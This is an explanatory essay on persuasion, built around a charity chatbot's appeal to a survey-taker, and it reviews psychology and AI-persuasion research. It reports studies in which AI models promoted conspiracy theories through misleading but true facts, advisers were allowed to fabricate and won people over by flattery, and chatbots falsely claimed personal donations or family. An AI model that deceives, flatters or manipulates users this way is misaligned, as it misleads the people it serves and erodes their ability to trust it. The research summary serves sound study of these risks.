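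*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Deference to a machine therefore can't be the main explanation. The change can also spread from a belief to an attitude. In a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, AI dialogues reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews (ADL, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

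Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested persuasion when hardly any evidence was available yet. They ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat did. The AI conversations also lowered belief more than a fixed list of the known facts, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk one. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on rebuttal and more on pointing out that an unanswered question isn't evidence of a plot. This is still an argument about evidence, though it contains almost no new facts.

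The same method can make beliefs less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told AI models to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for it. The ordinary version had similar effects. When the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points.

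Part of that drop occurred because the AI failed to argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. But some of the increase remained, because a persuader can mislead with true statements by leaving out their context. In Bayesian terms, the target overestimates the likelihood ratio by treating facts the persuader picked as a fair sample.

The difference in subject probably explains why these results seem to conflict with the finding that fabrication didn't help in political conversations. Most policies have true arguments on both sides, so a persuader loses little by being honest. Far fewer true arguments support a false conspiracy theory, so honesty limits its advocate much more.

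### Do long answers just look thorough?

If a chatbot gives twenty facts in a minute, the number of facts might impress someone who doesn't weigh any of them. Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that this can happen. They gave students three or nine arguments in favor of an exam. When the exam would not affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. Adding weak arguments did not help when the exam would affect them. Information density might therefore work as a peripheral cue.

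The best evidence on this comes from the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 believers. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the AI's conversation at a time:

| Version of the AI | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Full dialogue, told to persuade with evidence | 10.9 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told to be as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

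The short version used 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the full version, with no detectable loss of effect. Removing the facts reduced the effect by about two thirds. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. Friendliness also seems to have mattered little, since the informing and short versions both made far less effort to build rapport.

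Length alone is therefore a poor explanation. But the short version still made about 18 claims per conversation, down from 26, which would look thorough to most people. The experiment also couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the full effect. And the version without facts also lost its reasoning and sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the facts.

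Surface cues affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which a more conversational style made people trust a chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. Similarly, in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated the AI's arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one (an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), although the arguments in favour contained more falsehoods.

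Still, someone can think carefully about a claim without checking it, and can reason well from a fact that an AI made up. Two other results suggest that participants in the conspiracy studies were thinking. The change in their beliefs lasted, which Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts for the central route, and people who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more. Most likely, people respond to the content of the claims but mostly trust that they are true. A direct test would keep the number of claims fixed and vary how well they answer the person's own reasons, much as Petty and Cacioppo varied the quality of their arguments.

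### When a belief appeal fails

If Maria thinks any charity would say 85p, the figure gives her no reason to believe it. Distrust is often less absolute. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, added about 2 points to the fall in conspiracy belief. Among people with low trust, belief still fell by nearly 11 points. A persuader can build trust over repeated exchanges, but a chatbot with only one message would do better to offer evidence that Maria can check elsewhere, such as the charity's audited accounts.

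An appeal also changes little in the beliefs of someone who already agrees. If Maria starts with a probability of 0.95, evidence with a likelihood ratio of three raises it only to about 0.98.

An appeal can change a belief that has no bearing on the decision, and this failure is the hardest to notice. Conversations about Kirk's killing reduced belief in conspiracies around it but had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low. The petition study found a similar gap between support and signatures. If Maria is keeping her £10 for her sister, the program can raise her belief from 0.4 to 0.67 and record a success even though she still doesn't give the £2.

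## Appeals that change what someone does

Maria now thinks it more likely than not that most of the money reaches children, but she hasn't donated any of her £10. Campbell would have advised the chatbot to connect giving £2 to something she wants. Isabella Poggi, an Italian psychologist who co-wrote the 2011 chapter with Guerini, calls this *goal hooking*, in which the persuader presents the proposed act as a means to a goal the target already has. Maria already wants to help children, so the chatbot only has to get her to see giving £2 as a way to do that.

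### Hooking an act to a goal

A group that included Poggi worked out what the hook has to hold on to. According to de Rosis, Mazzotta and colleagues (2006), in *Persuasion Artifices to Promote Wellbeing*, someone whose mind is coherent will intend to do an act if four conditions hold:

- They value a goal highly.
- The goal is active, meaning that it is on their mind.
- They believe that the act will achieve it.
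- They are able to do the act.

Maria may care a great deal about children and still not be thinking of them while she fills in a survey about toothpaste. Reminding her of them would then affect her actions more than another figure from the accounts.

The researchers asked people to write to an obstinate friend and persuade her to eat more fruit and vegetables, and collected 33 messages. One writer recommended vegetables, explained that they strengthen muscles and bones, and suggested leaving out some meat or sweets to make room. Few of the other messages were as orderly. Many appealed to the friend's feelings, or pointed out that her diet didn't match her concern for her health. In the scenario, the friend already met all four conditions and ate badly anyway, so the conditions make an intention likely without guaranteeing it. De Rosis and colleagues then modeled persuasion with probabilities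 instead of strict rules.

A persuader can also change which goals an act appears to serve. *A Goal Systematic Approach to Persuasion* (2023) describes doing this by pointing out other goals that the act helps or harms. The chatbot might add that giving would be a pleasant end to a dull survey, while Maria's sister might mention the rent. The same chapter says that appeals work better when they come with a substitute that still meets the person's needs. For example, someone trying to persuade a friend to stop eating meat could offer a good bean burger.

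### The case for giving, and how to question it

The computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon developed an argumentation scheme for proposals to act, comparable to Walton's scheme for expert opinion:

In circumstances R, do action A, to bring about new circumstances S, which realise goal G and promote value V.

An appeal to Maria might be: "You have just earned £10 (R). If you give £2 (A), the charity can serve another breakfast (S), so one child won't start school hungry (G). That would be a kind thing to do (V)." The scheme separates S from G because an act has many results and people usually want only some of them. It includes V because people can share a goal for different reasons. For example, someone else might want to feed the child because it is fair.

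Atkinson and Bench-Capon list more than a dozen critical questions. These are among the main ones:

- *Are the circumstances as described?* The £10 may not have reached Maria's account yet.
- *Will the act have the stated result?* Her £2 may go on office rent.
- *Will that result achieve the goal?* The breakfast may go to a child who has already eaten.
- *Is there another way to achieve the goal?* Maria could take food to the school herself.
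- *Does the act have a bad side effect?* It may take her account below zero.
- *Does the act rule out another that would promote some other value?* She can't also give the same £2 to her sister.

The question about rival acts reveals a reason for keeping the money that the 85p figure did not address. Maria and the chatbot could agree on every fact about the charity, the child and the sister, and still disagree about the £2 because Maria puts loyalty to her family above kindness to strangers. In Bench-Capon's formal work on argument, an objection fails if the audience ranks the value behind the original argument above the value behind the objection. Two audiences can therefore hear the same arguments and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

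### From a wish to an intention

*The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006) divides the path from wanting something to acting on it into stages and lists the beliefs that matter at each.

| Stage of the goal | Beliefs that matter | What could stop Maria here |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Beliefs that call the goal up | Nothing has reminded her of hungry children |
| Pursuable | That the goal is impossible, already achieved or about to come about by itself | She thinks the government will pay for the breakfasts |
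| Chosen | About cost, conflict with other goals, value and urgency | She thinks her sister needs the money more |
| Executive (ready to carry out) | That a particular act serves the goal, and that she can do it | She thinks the charity is wasteful, or that her card has expired |

Beliefs at the "pursuable" stage can only stop Maria from going further. She doesn't need any positive conviction to get past this stage, so an appeal there has to remove a belief, for instance by telling her that the government has no such plan. The 85p figure helps only once she is asking whether this charity is a good means. Each of the other obstacles needs a different message.

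The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, set out in full in 1991, covers much of the same ground with a sum:

I = w₁A + w₂N + w₃C

I is the strength of the intention. A is the person's attitude towards the act, N is the perceived norm (whether people who matter to them would approve, or do the same), and C is perceived control, which is how easy they think the act would be. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the importance of A, N and C. Ajzen calculates A from the person's beliefs about the act's consequences. He multiplies how likely the person thinks each consequence is by how good or bad it would be, then adds up the results.

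Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maria considers only one consequence, that the money reaches children, and values it at 10. Her attitude was 4 when she put the probability at 0.4, and it rises to 6.7 after the 85p figure. Let N be 3 and C be 8, with weights of 0.5 on attitude, 0.2 on N and 0.3 on C. Her intention then rises from 2 + 0.6 + 2.4 = 5.0 to 3.35 + 0.6 + 2.4 = 6.35. Telling her instead that most people who finish the survey give something might raise N from 3 to 7, which would add only 0.8 to her intention. But if she cared mostly about what others do, with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the 85p figure would add 0.27 and the message about other people would add 2.4.

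Researchers estimate the weights by comparing many people, so the weights describe how those who intend to act differ from those who don't, not how one person would respond to a message. In a 2001 review of 185 studies, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found that the three terms accounted for 39% of the variation in intentions. That is a lot for three terms, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some researchers add other terms, such as the regret a person expects to feel.

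### Tying an act to an occasion

Even after all these stages, Maria may forget to give on payday. Such lapses are common enough that researchers have measured the gap between intention and action. In the 1990s the German psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy, the *implementation intention* or if-then plan, which ties an act to a cue. "I intend to give £2" becomes "If I see my wages in my account, then I will open the charity's page and give £2." Gollwitzer argues that these plans work because people notice the cue more readily and respond to it with little further thought.

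In 2002 Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran tried to get students to exercise. One group read about heart disease and how exercise helps prevent it. Another read the same material and wrote down when and where they would exercise in the coming week. The reading strengthened students' intentions to exercise, but just 35% of the reading-only group exercised that week, compared with 38% of a control group and 91% of the group that also made a plan. Planning did not make students any more worried about their hearts, or more determined to exercise, than reading alone did.

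The students reported their own exercise, and some may have exaggerated. Katherine Milkman and colleagues used clinic records in 2011 and found a much smaller effect. They wrote to employees of an American company about free flu vaccinations at work. Adding a few printed lines where employees could write down a date and time raised the vaccination rate from about 33% to 37%, which is still a good result for such a small change.

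*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests of if-then plans and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. With effects of that size, the typical person with a plan does better than about 61% to 75% of people without one. Plans helped more when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them, and were strongly motivated to begin with. A persuader who asks Maria to name a time will therefore have much less effect if she means to keep her money than if she already wants to give.

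### Two requests instead of one

Persuaders can also get people to agree to a request by making a different one first. In the *foot-in-the-door* technique, the first request is small. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. They telephoned Californian housewives and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the household products. Of the women who received only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those the researchers had rung three days earlier with a few questions about soap.

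In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed without any earlier request, but 76% did if the researchers had first asked them to display a small sign about safe driving. An earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful also raised agreement, to 47%, although the petition had nothing to do with road safety and a different person made the second request.

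The usual explanation is that people draw conclusions about themselves from what they do. On this account, signing the petition leads people to see themselves as public-spirited, which makes them more willing to accept an ugly sign. The chatbot could use the technique by asking Maria to sign a statement about child poverty before it mentions money.

The *door-in-the-face* technique reverses the order. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours taking a group of young offenders to the zoo, and 17% agreed. Other students were first asked for much more, to counsel a young offender for two hours a week for at least two years. After they refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. When the researchers described both requests but asked only for the trip, 25% agreed, so merely hearing about the larger request had less effect than refusing it. The chatbot might ask Maria for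 £50 and, if she refused, ask for £2.

The technique failed in another experiment when a different person made the smaller request. This suggests that the students were responding to what looked like a concession, which only the original asker could make. The petition and lawn sign requests did not have to come from the same person, so the two techniques probably work in different ways. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment in 2021 and found the effect again. But a 1984 review by James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon found only small average effects for both techniques, even in favourable conditions, so the original figures are a poor guide to what a fundraiser could expect.

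### Labels, promises and threats

If people act on what they think they are like, telling them what they are like might change what they do. Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen tested this in Chicago classrooms in 1975. Over several days, one class heard repeatedly that it was tidy, while another heard that it ought to be. When the researchers then handed out wrapped sweets, the class told it was tidy put more than 80% of the wrappers in the bin, and the class told it ought to be tidy put in fewer than half.

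The evidence for subtler labels is weaker. In a small experiment before the 2008 American presidential election, Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked some Californians how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". Turnout was 96% in the "voter" group and 82% in the other. Alan Gerber and colleagues tested the same contrast on more than 4,000 people and reported in 2016 that it made no detectable difference. The wrapper study gives better support than the voter studies for a chatbot calling Maria "a generous person", but in that study a teacher repeated the label every day for a week, whereas Maria would read it once on a screen.

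Promises and threats can get Maria to donate, but they can't make her think well of the charity. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, uses the name "Pascal law" for the principle that nobody can change another agent's beliefs by promising or threatening. If the chatbot offered Maria £5 to believe that the charity is efficient, she could only pretend to believe it. But it could pay her £5 to read the accounts, which is an action, and the accounts might then convince her.

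A reward can also weaken the motives people already had. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) sent pairs of Israeli school students out to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs offered a 1% commission and 219 for pairs offered 10%. The researchers paid the commissions from their own funds. Penalties can also increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who came late, lateness roughly doubled. The students may have begun to see a good deed as a badly paid job, and the parents may have seen the fine as a fee for extra childcare.

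It isn't always clear whether someone is making a promise. Haigh, Stewart and colleagues (2011) give the example of a patient who is told, "If you choose treatment X, then your quality of life will improve." A doctor may mean this as a tip, but a promise implies a stronger link between the treatment and the improvement, so a patient who hears it as one is more likely to choose the treatment than the doctor intended. "If you give £2, a child will eat tomorrow" is ambiguous in the same way, and a charity has an interest in keeping it ambiguous.

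### Does every act need a new belief?

Guerini and colleagues attribute to Castelfranchi the claim that, except by coercion, the only way to make someone do something is to change their beliefs. They cite his *Reasons* (1996), which analyzes how beliefs guide a goal step by step until the agent achieves it or gives it up. Much of the evidence fits this claim. Goal hooking works only if Maria believes that the act serves her goal. A threat moves her only if she believes it, so the exception for coercion is needed for physical force and not for threats. Ajzen traces attitudes, perceived norms and perceived control back to beliefs.

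To test the claim, it helps to state it exactly. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, define persuasion and influence in a formal logic. With i for the persuader and j for the target, their definitions are, in slightly simplified notation:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i sees to it that] X Bⱼ φ

Influences(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i sees to it that] X [j rationally sees to it that] φ

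Kᵢ means that i knows something, given what i has chosen to do. X means "at the next moment", and Bⱼ φ means that j believes φ. "Sees to it" requires that the result was not certain to happen regardless of what i did. Persuasion therefore results in j believing something, while influence results in an action that j takes if j is rational.

Bonnet and colleagues prove that persuasion can be enough for influence. Their proof concerns an optimist, who always picks an option whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other. Suppose the chatbot knows that Maria is such an optimist and is free to give. If it persuades her that giving could turn out well and that nothing else would, it thereby influences her to give.

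This establishes that changing beliefs is one way to change actions. Castelfranchi claims it is the only way, but the logic has a counterexample. In the paper's running example, an online bot persuades John, who has back pain, to buy a drug by falsely telling him it isn't addictive. John's wife Ann learns that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so he stops taking them without her having to change his mind about them. The paper's term for this is "regimentation", which means influencing someone by changing their options. Hiding pills isn't really force, so the exception has to cover any change in a person's options, including a charity putting a one-click donation button on its page.

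With that correction, the claim holds inside the logic, but only because of the assumption that every possible course of events is good, bad or neutral for each agent and that nothing anyone does can alter these values. If a rational agent's options and values stay the same, then, ties aside, it can change course only because its beliefs have changed.

Castelfranchi later accepted that people's values change. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he notes that the weight of a goal in a decision does not always depend on beliefs alone, because needs and emotions can increase it directly. For example, a picture of a pizza at lunchtime can make a hungry person want one without informing them of anything. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier postulate with Paglieri that nobody can activate or pursue a goal without supporting beliefs, although they had already listed goals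 that emotion triggers as an open problem.

The effect of if-then plans casts doubt on a different assumption, that people do what they judge best when the time comes. The students who planned their exercise had the same information about heart disease as those who only read about it, and their intentions to exercise were no stronger. In the lawn-sign experiment, the petition contained no information about road safety. In both cases the persuader changed what people did without giving them a new belief about whether it was worth doing.

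A defender of Castelfranchi can reply that the beliefs in question are about the self or the occasion. Signing the petition led people to believe that they were public-spirited, and making the plan led the students to believe that Tuesday at six was the time to run. This reply is convincing for labels, since "you are tidy" is a statement that children can believe. It is less convincing for staged requests, because David Gorassini and James Olson found in 1995 that changes in how helpful people thought they were did not account for whether they agreed to the second request. The reply also seems to reverse cause and effect for plans, since Maria's decision to give on payday produces her belief that she will.

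However, if the reply counts every change of mind before an act as a change of belief, no experiment could count against the claim, and the claim no longer helps anyone choose a strategy. Quoting the accounts to Maria and asking her to pick a date would both "change her beliefs", but the first is useful when she doubts the charity and the second when she is forgetful. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that action-changing appeals nearly always rely on beliefs the target already has, but don't have to change any belief about the merits of the act.

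Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret, in *Cognitive Planning for Persuasive Multimodal Interaction*, describe persuasive programs that plan how to change any part of a person's state of mind, or the person's behaviour directly. Their model of the mind adds moral values and preferences to beliefs, desires and intentions, and allows an emotion to bypass deliberation, as when fear makes someone run. It also covers influence without words. For example, a woman might leave her office door ajar, expecting a colleague to infer that she is busy and not knock.

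Lorini and colleagues applied the approach to an artificial agent that encourages people to take up a sport. It follows motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which people work through their own reasons for and against a change. The agent first makes the person aware that sitting all day conflicts with their goal of being healthy, which is another example of goal hooking. According to the paper, talking with a persuasive agent outside the laboratory can significantly raise people's confidence that they can overcome the obstacles to exercise. But it may have only a limited effect on whether they plan any exercise, so they may still need someone to ask when they will do it.

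## Strategies that rely on the relationship between the parties

If Maria's sister asked her to give the charity £2, Maria would probably do it without thinking about its accounts. A stranger who asked in the same words might get nothing. Her sister can draw on years of affection and favours, and a persuader with any relationship to the target can draw on something similar.

### What a relationship supplies

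| Resource | What must hold | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The target accepts that the persuader has a right to ask and that they have a duty to comply | Action |
| Expertise | The target thinks the persuader knows the subject and is honest about it | Belief, and action through belief |
| Power to reward or punish | The target thinks the persuader can and will deliver, and will know whether they complied | Action |
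| Liking | The target likes the persuader and wants to stay on good terms | Both |
| Shared identity | The target sees the persuader as one of their own group, and the group matters to the question | Both |
| Obligation | The target feels that they have received something and ought to return it | Action |
| Example of others | The target believes that people like them have already done it | Both |

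Much of this table goes back to the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who listed five bases of power in 1959. They separated expertise from the right to give orders, although people call both "authority". Maria's manager can get her to fill in a form she thinks is useless, but her doctor can't order her to take a pill and has to convince her that it will help.

The example of others works in two ways. If most people who finish the survey give something, Maria may conclude that the charity is sound, or she may not want to be the odd one out.

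Herbert Kelman showed in 1958 that these resources differ in how long their effects last. He played American students a recorded argument about the future of Black colleges. When the speaker was a man who controlled their college's funding, the students agreed with him only if they thought he would see their answers, so his power changed what they said but not what they thought. A student leader also influenced the anonymous answers they gave straight afterwards, but only an expert changed their thinking in a way that still showed in a later questionnaire.

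### Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen techniques

In 1967 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published a list of sixteen "compliance-gaining" techniques, meaning ways to get someone to do what you want. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, sets out their definitions, shortened here:

| Technique | What the persuader does or tells the target |
|---|---|
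| Promise | I will reward you if you comply |
| Threat | I will punish you if you don't |
| Positive and negative expertise | Good things will follow if you comply, or bad things if you don't, because of how the world works |
| Liking | Is friendly and helpful, to put the target in a good mood |
| Pre-giving | Rewards the target before asking |
| Aversive stimulation | Keeps punishing the target until they comply |
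| Debt | You owe me for past favours |
| Moral appeal | It would be immoral to refuse |
| Positive and negative self-feeling | You will feel better about yourself if you comply, or worse if you don't |
| Positive and negative altercasting | A good person would comply, or only a bad person would refuse |
| Altruism | I need this badly, so do it for me |
| Positive and negative esteem | People you value will think better of you if you comply, or worse if you don't |

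Marwell and Schmitt wrote a message for each of their 16 techniques in each of four situations, and asked 608 students which of the 64 messages they would use. They derived five groups of techniques from the answers: rewarding activity (such as promises), punishing activity (such as threats), expertise, activation of impersonal commitments (such as moral appeals) and activation of personal commitments (such as debts).

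Boster objected that these groups describe the students, not the techniques. In his model, persuaders guess how pleasant or unpleasant a message will be for the listener, and use it if it is pleasant enough to pass their own ethical threshold. Allowing for random error in the guess, the probability that person p would use message i is:

P(p uses i) = Φ(Aᵢ − Tₚ)

The probability that a person would use a message rises from 0 to 1 with the message's expected effect on the listener's feelings, and is one half when that effect equals the person's threshold. Nearly everyone rejects threats, so answers about threats only distinguish the least scrupulous people from the rest, while answers about friendly messages only distinguish the most scrupulous. Harsh messages therefore correlate with one another, as do friendly ones, and the statistical method produces several groups from what is really a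 single scale. When Boster reanalysed the data, the data fitted the single scale.

He also pointed out that anyone can tell from a promise's meaning, without a survey, whether it belongs under "rewarding activity". Examining meaning also shows that some categories overlap. A father who tells his son that the boy's friends would be proud of him for doing well in maths is using positive esteem, but also positive expertise, because he is describing a good consequence.

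### Cialdini's principles

Robert Cialdini, who ran the zoo-trip experiment, spent years training alongside salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters to find out what reliably works, according to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*. He settled on six principles: reciprocity, liking, authority, social proof (the example of others), consistency with what one has already said or done, and scarcity. He later added unity, or shared identity.

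The two lists overlap most on favours and friendliness. Pre-giving and debt both depend on reciprocity, and liking appears on both lists. Altercasting roughly matches consistency, since both appeal to the kind of person the target claims to be.

Marwell and Schmitt's "expertise" differs from Cialdini's authority, though the two look similar. Expertise is a claim about consequences, which anyone can make, while authority depends on who is speaking. Esteem also differs from social proof, because esteem concerns what other people will think of Maria and social proof concerns what they have done themselves. Scarcity has no counterpart among Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen techniques. Cialdini leaves out promises and threats because he takes it for granted that people respond to material self-interest.

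Marwell and Schmitt list things a persuader can say or do, whereas Cialdini lists reasons why a target agrees. If a colleague buys Maria lunch and then asks her for a favour, the colleague has used pre-giving, one of Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen techniques, and Maria may agree out of reciprocity, liking or both. The techniques are therefore easier to find in a transcript, but Cialdini's principles are more useful for working out why a technique succeeded.

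### What a machine can draw on

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues repeated experiments on how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, participants rated a tutoring program higher on the computer that had run it than on a different one, as if to be polite, though they denied doing this. In another, people who believed that their result depended on the computer's performance as well as their own treated it as a teammate and followed its suggestions more. Giving the person and the computer the same team label did not have this effect on its own.

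People respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines, a finding known as "computers are social actors." *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) extends the term "social actor" to language models on the grounds that their output shapes what people do, whether or not the models are conscious.

The charity's chatbot still can't use most of the strategies available to Maria's sister. It can't punish Maria, and any reward would have to come from the charity. It holds no office, belongs to none of her groups and has never given money to anyone. But it can seem expert, because it answers quickly and in detail. If it runs on an assistant she uses every day, it will also be familiar, and she may feel that she owes it something for past help. It can even seem impartial, because a machine has no obvious use for her £2, even though the charity that wants the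 money wrote its instructions.

### Telling people that the persuader is a bot

A label should weaken these impressions if they depend on people forgetting what they are talking to. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) paid 790 people $2 each to talk to a chatbot that asked them to give some of the money to Save the Children. The chatbot's name appeared beside every message as either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The label made almost no difference to whether people thought they had talked to a human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36% thought they had, compared with 34% of those who saw "Jessie".

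People who thought the chatbot Jessie was human had about one and a half times the odds of donating. Personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" also worked better on them. Shi and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that people treat computers and humans alike. But they randomly assigned only Jessie's label, not what participants believed, so enjoying the conversation might have made people both more likely to take Jessie for a human and more willing to give.

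Hardly anyone now mistakes a chatbot for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. At least 98% knew it was an AI, even in the group that saw no label. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This group also thought the chatbot was colder and more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind it.

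Since August 2026, European law has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Nearly everyone using a chat window already knows they are talking to one, but they don't know what the chatbot is meant to get them to do. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning this aim from the effect of reading that the chatbot was instructed to conceal it, which would make most people wary.

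A vaguer warning may not help people recognise persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers read that a chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" beside them, but the warning and label did not make the chatbot's persuasion recognisable. The label may have described the product without explaining why the chatbot was praising it.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

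People could also judge a chatbot by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again.

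The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed the AI to make things up. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one the participant was unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The fourth, with 386 people recruited online, compared an AI with human participants acting as advisers. "Feedback" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

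| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after an adviser that was always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance. With feedback, people became more careful, but not careful enough. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI's reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

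Across conversations in the fourth experiment, participants settled on the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation: when the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of people sided with an AI and 50% with a human. People seem to trust AI a lot at first and lose that trust only when they see it fail. Human advisers gained little from a good record, perhaps because they often explained even the right answer badly.

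This trust may not amount to a relationship. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if they had been wrong. People can learn that a signal is reliable without having a relationship with its source, as they do with a thermometer. Five short chats in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of daily use, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. Text conversations don't show what people can do in person, either. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rapport and standing may matter more face to face, though they cite studies in which video added little to political messages and sympathetic listening added nothing.

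Jones and colleagues also classified the strategies used in the conversations. They drew up 50 candidates from transcripts, and two people used these to label 141 conversations. The researchers dropped three strategies that the labellers never used, kept those on which the labellers agreed well enough, and merged related ones. This left 25 strategies in 14 categories, of which ten applied to the adviser and four to the participant. Flattery remained a separate category, while "misleading statements" combined five strategies. Agreement between the labellers, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 for every category except misleading statements, where it was 0.36.

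An AI model then labelled all 3,563 conversations. Flattery appeared in 33% of those with an AI adviser and 3% of those with a human one. The AI's odds of success were about one and a half times as high when it flattered the participant, and two and a half times as high when it did so in its opening message. The early timing makes it less likely that the AI was merely complimenting people it had already persuaded, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show whether flattery caused the success. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, but that link disappeared when the researchers accounted for the other strategies. The AI also tended to cite authorities when people disagreed with it, so the appeals may not have caused the failures.

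### Claims that only a person can make

Shi and colleagues' chatbot took its appeals from conversations in which people had tried to persuade each other. They included "I will donate to Save the Children myself" and a story about how the speaker and a brother had replaced birthday presents with donations. These may well have been true when people wrote them, but they were false when the chatbot used them, because it had no money to donate and no brother.

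If the charity spends 85p in the pound on its work, that evidence is as true from a chatbot as from the charity's director. But a claim about the speaker can become false when a different speaker repeats it word for word, and it then stops being a reason to donate. If someone else who earned £10 from the survey gave £2 of it, Maria learns that a person in her position thought the cause was worth the money. A chatbot gives up no money, so she can't learn this from its "donation", and she has no way to check it as she could check the charity's accounts.

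Labelling the bot is a weak remedy, since many people took even "Jessie (bot)" for a human. Pretending to be human can also backfire. In the experiment, people who saw only the name "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least likely to donate, though they may have become suspicious because the conversation was going badly.

A charity can replace some of these claims with true ones, but not "as a parent myself", which can't be true of a chatbot. The charity's chatbot could tell Maria how many people gave after the last survey, or share a real donor's story and attribute it to that donor. It could also honestly offer to match her £2 if the charity has found someone to pay.

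## Strategies that use emotion

Being tired, cheerful or annoyed about the survey may affect whether Maria accepts an offer to match her £2. Guerini and colleagues list four emotional factors that a persuader may consider: what the target feels now, what emotion the persuader shows, what the message will make the target feel, and what the persuader actually feels.

### Which factors apply to a machine

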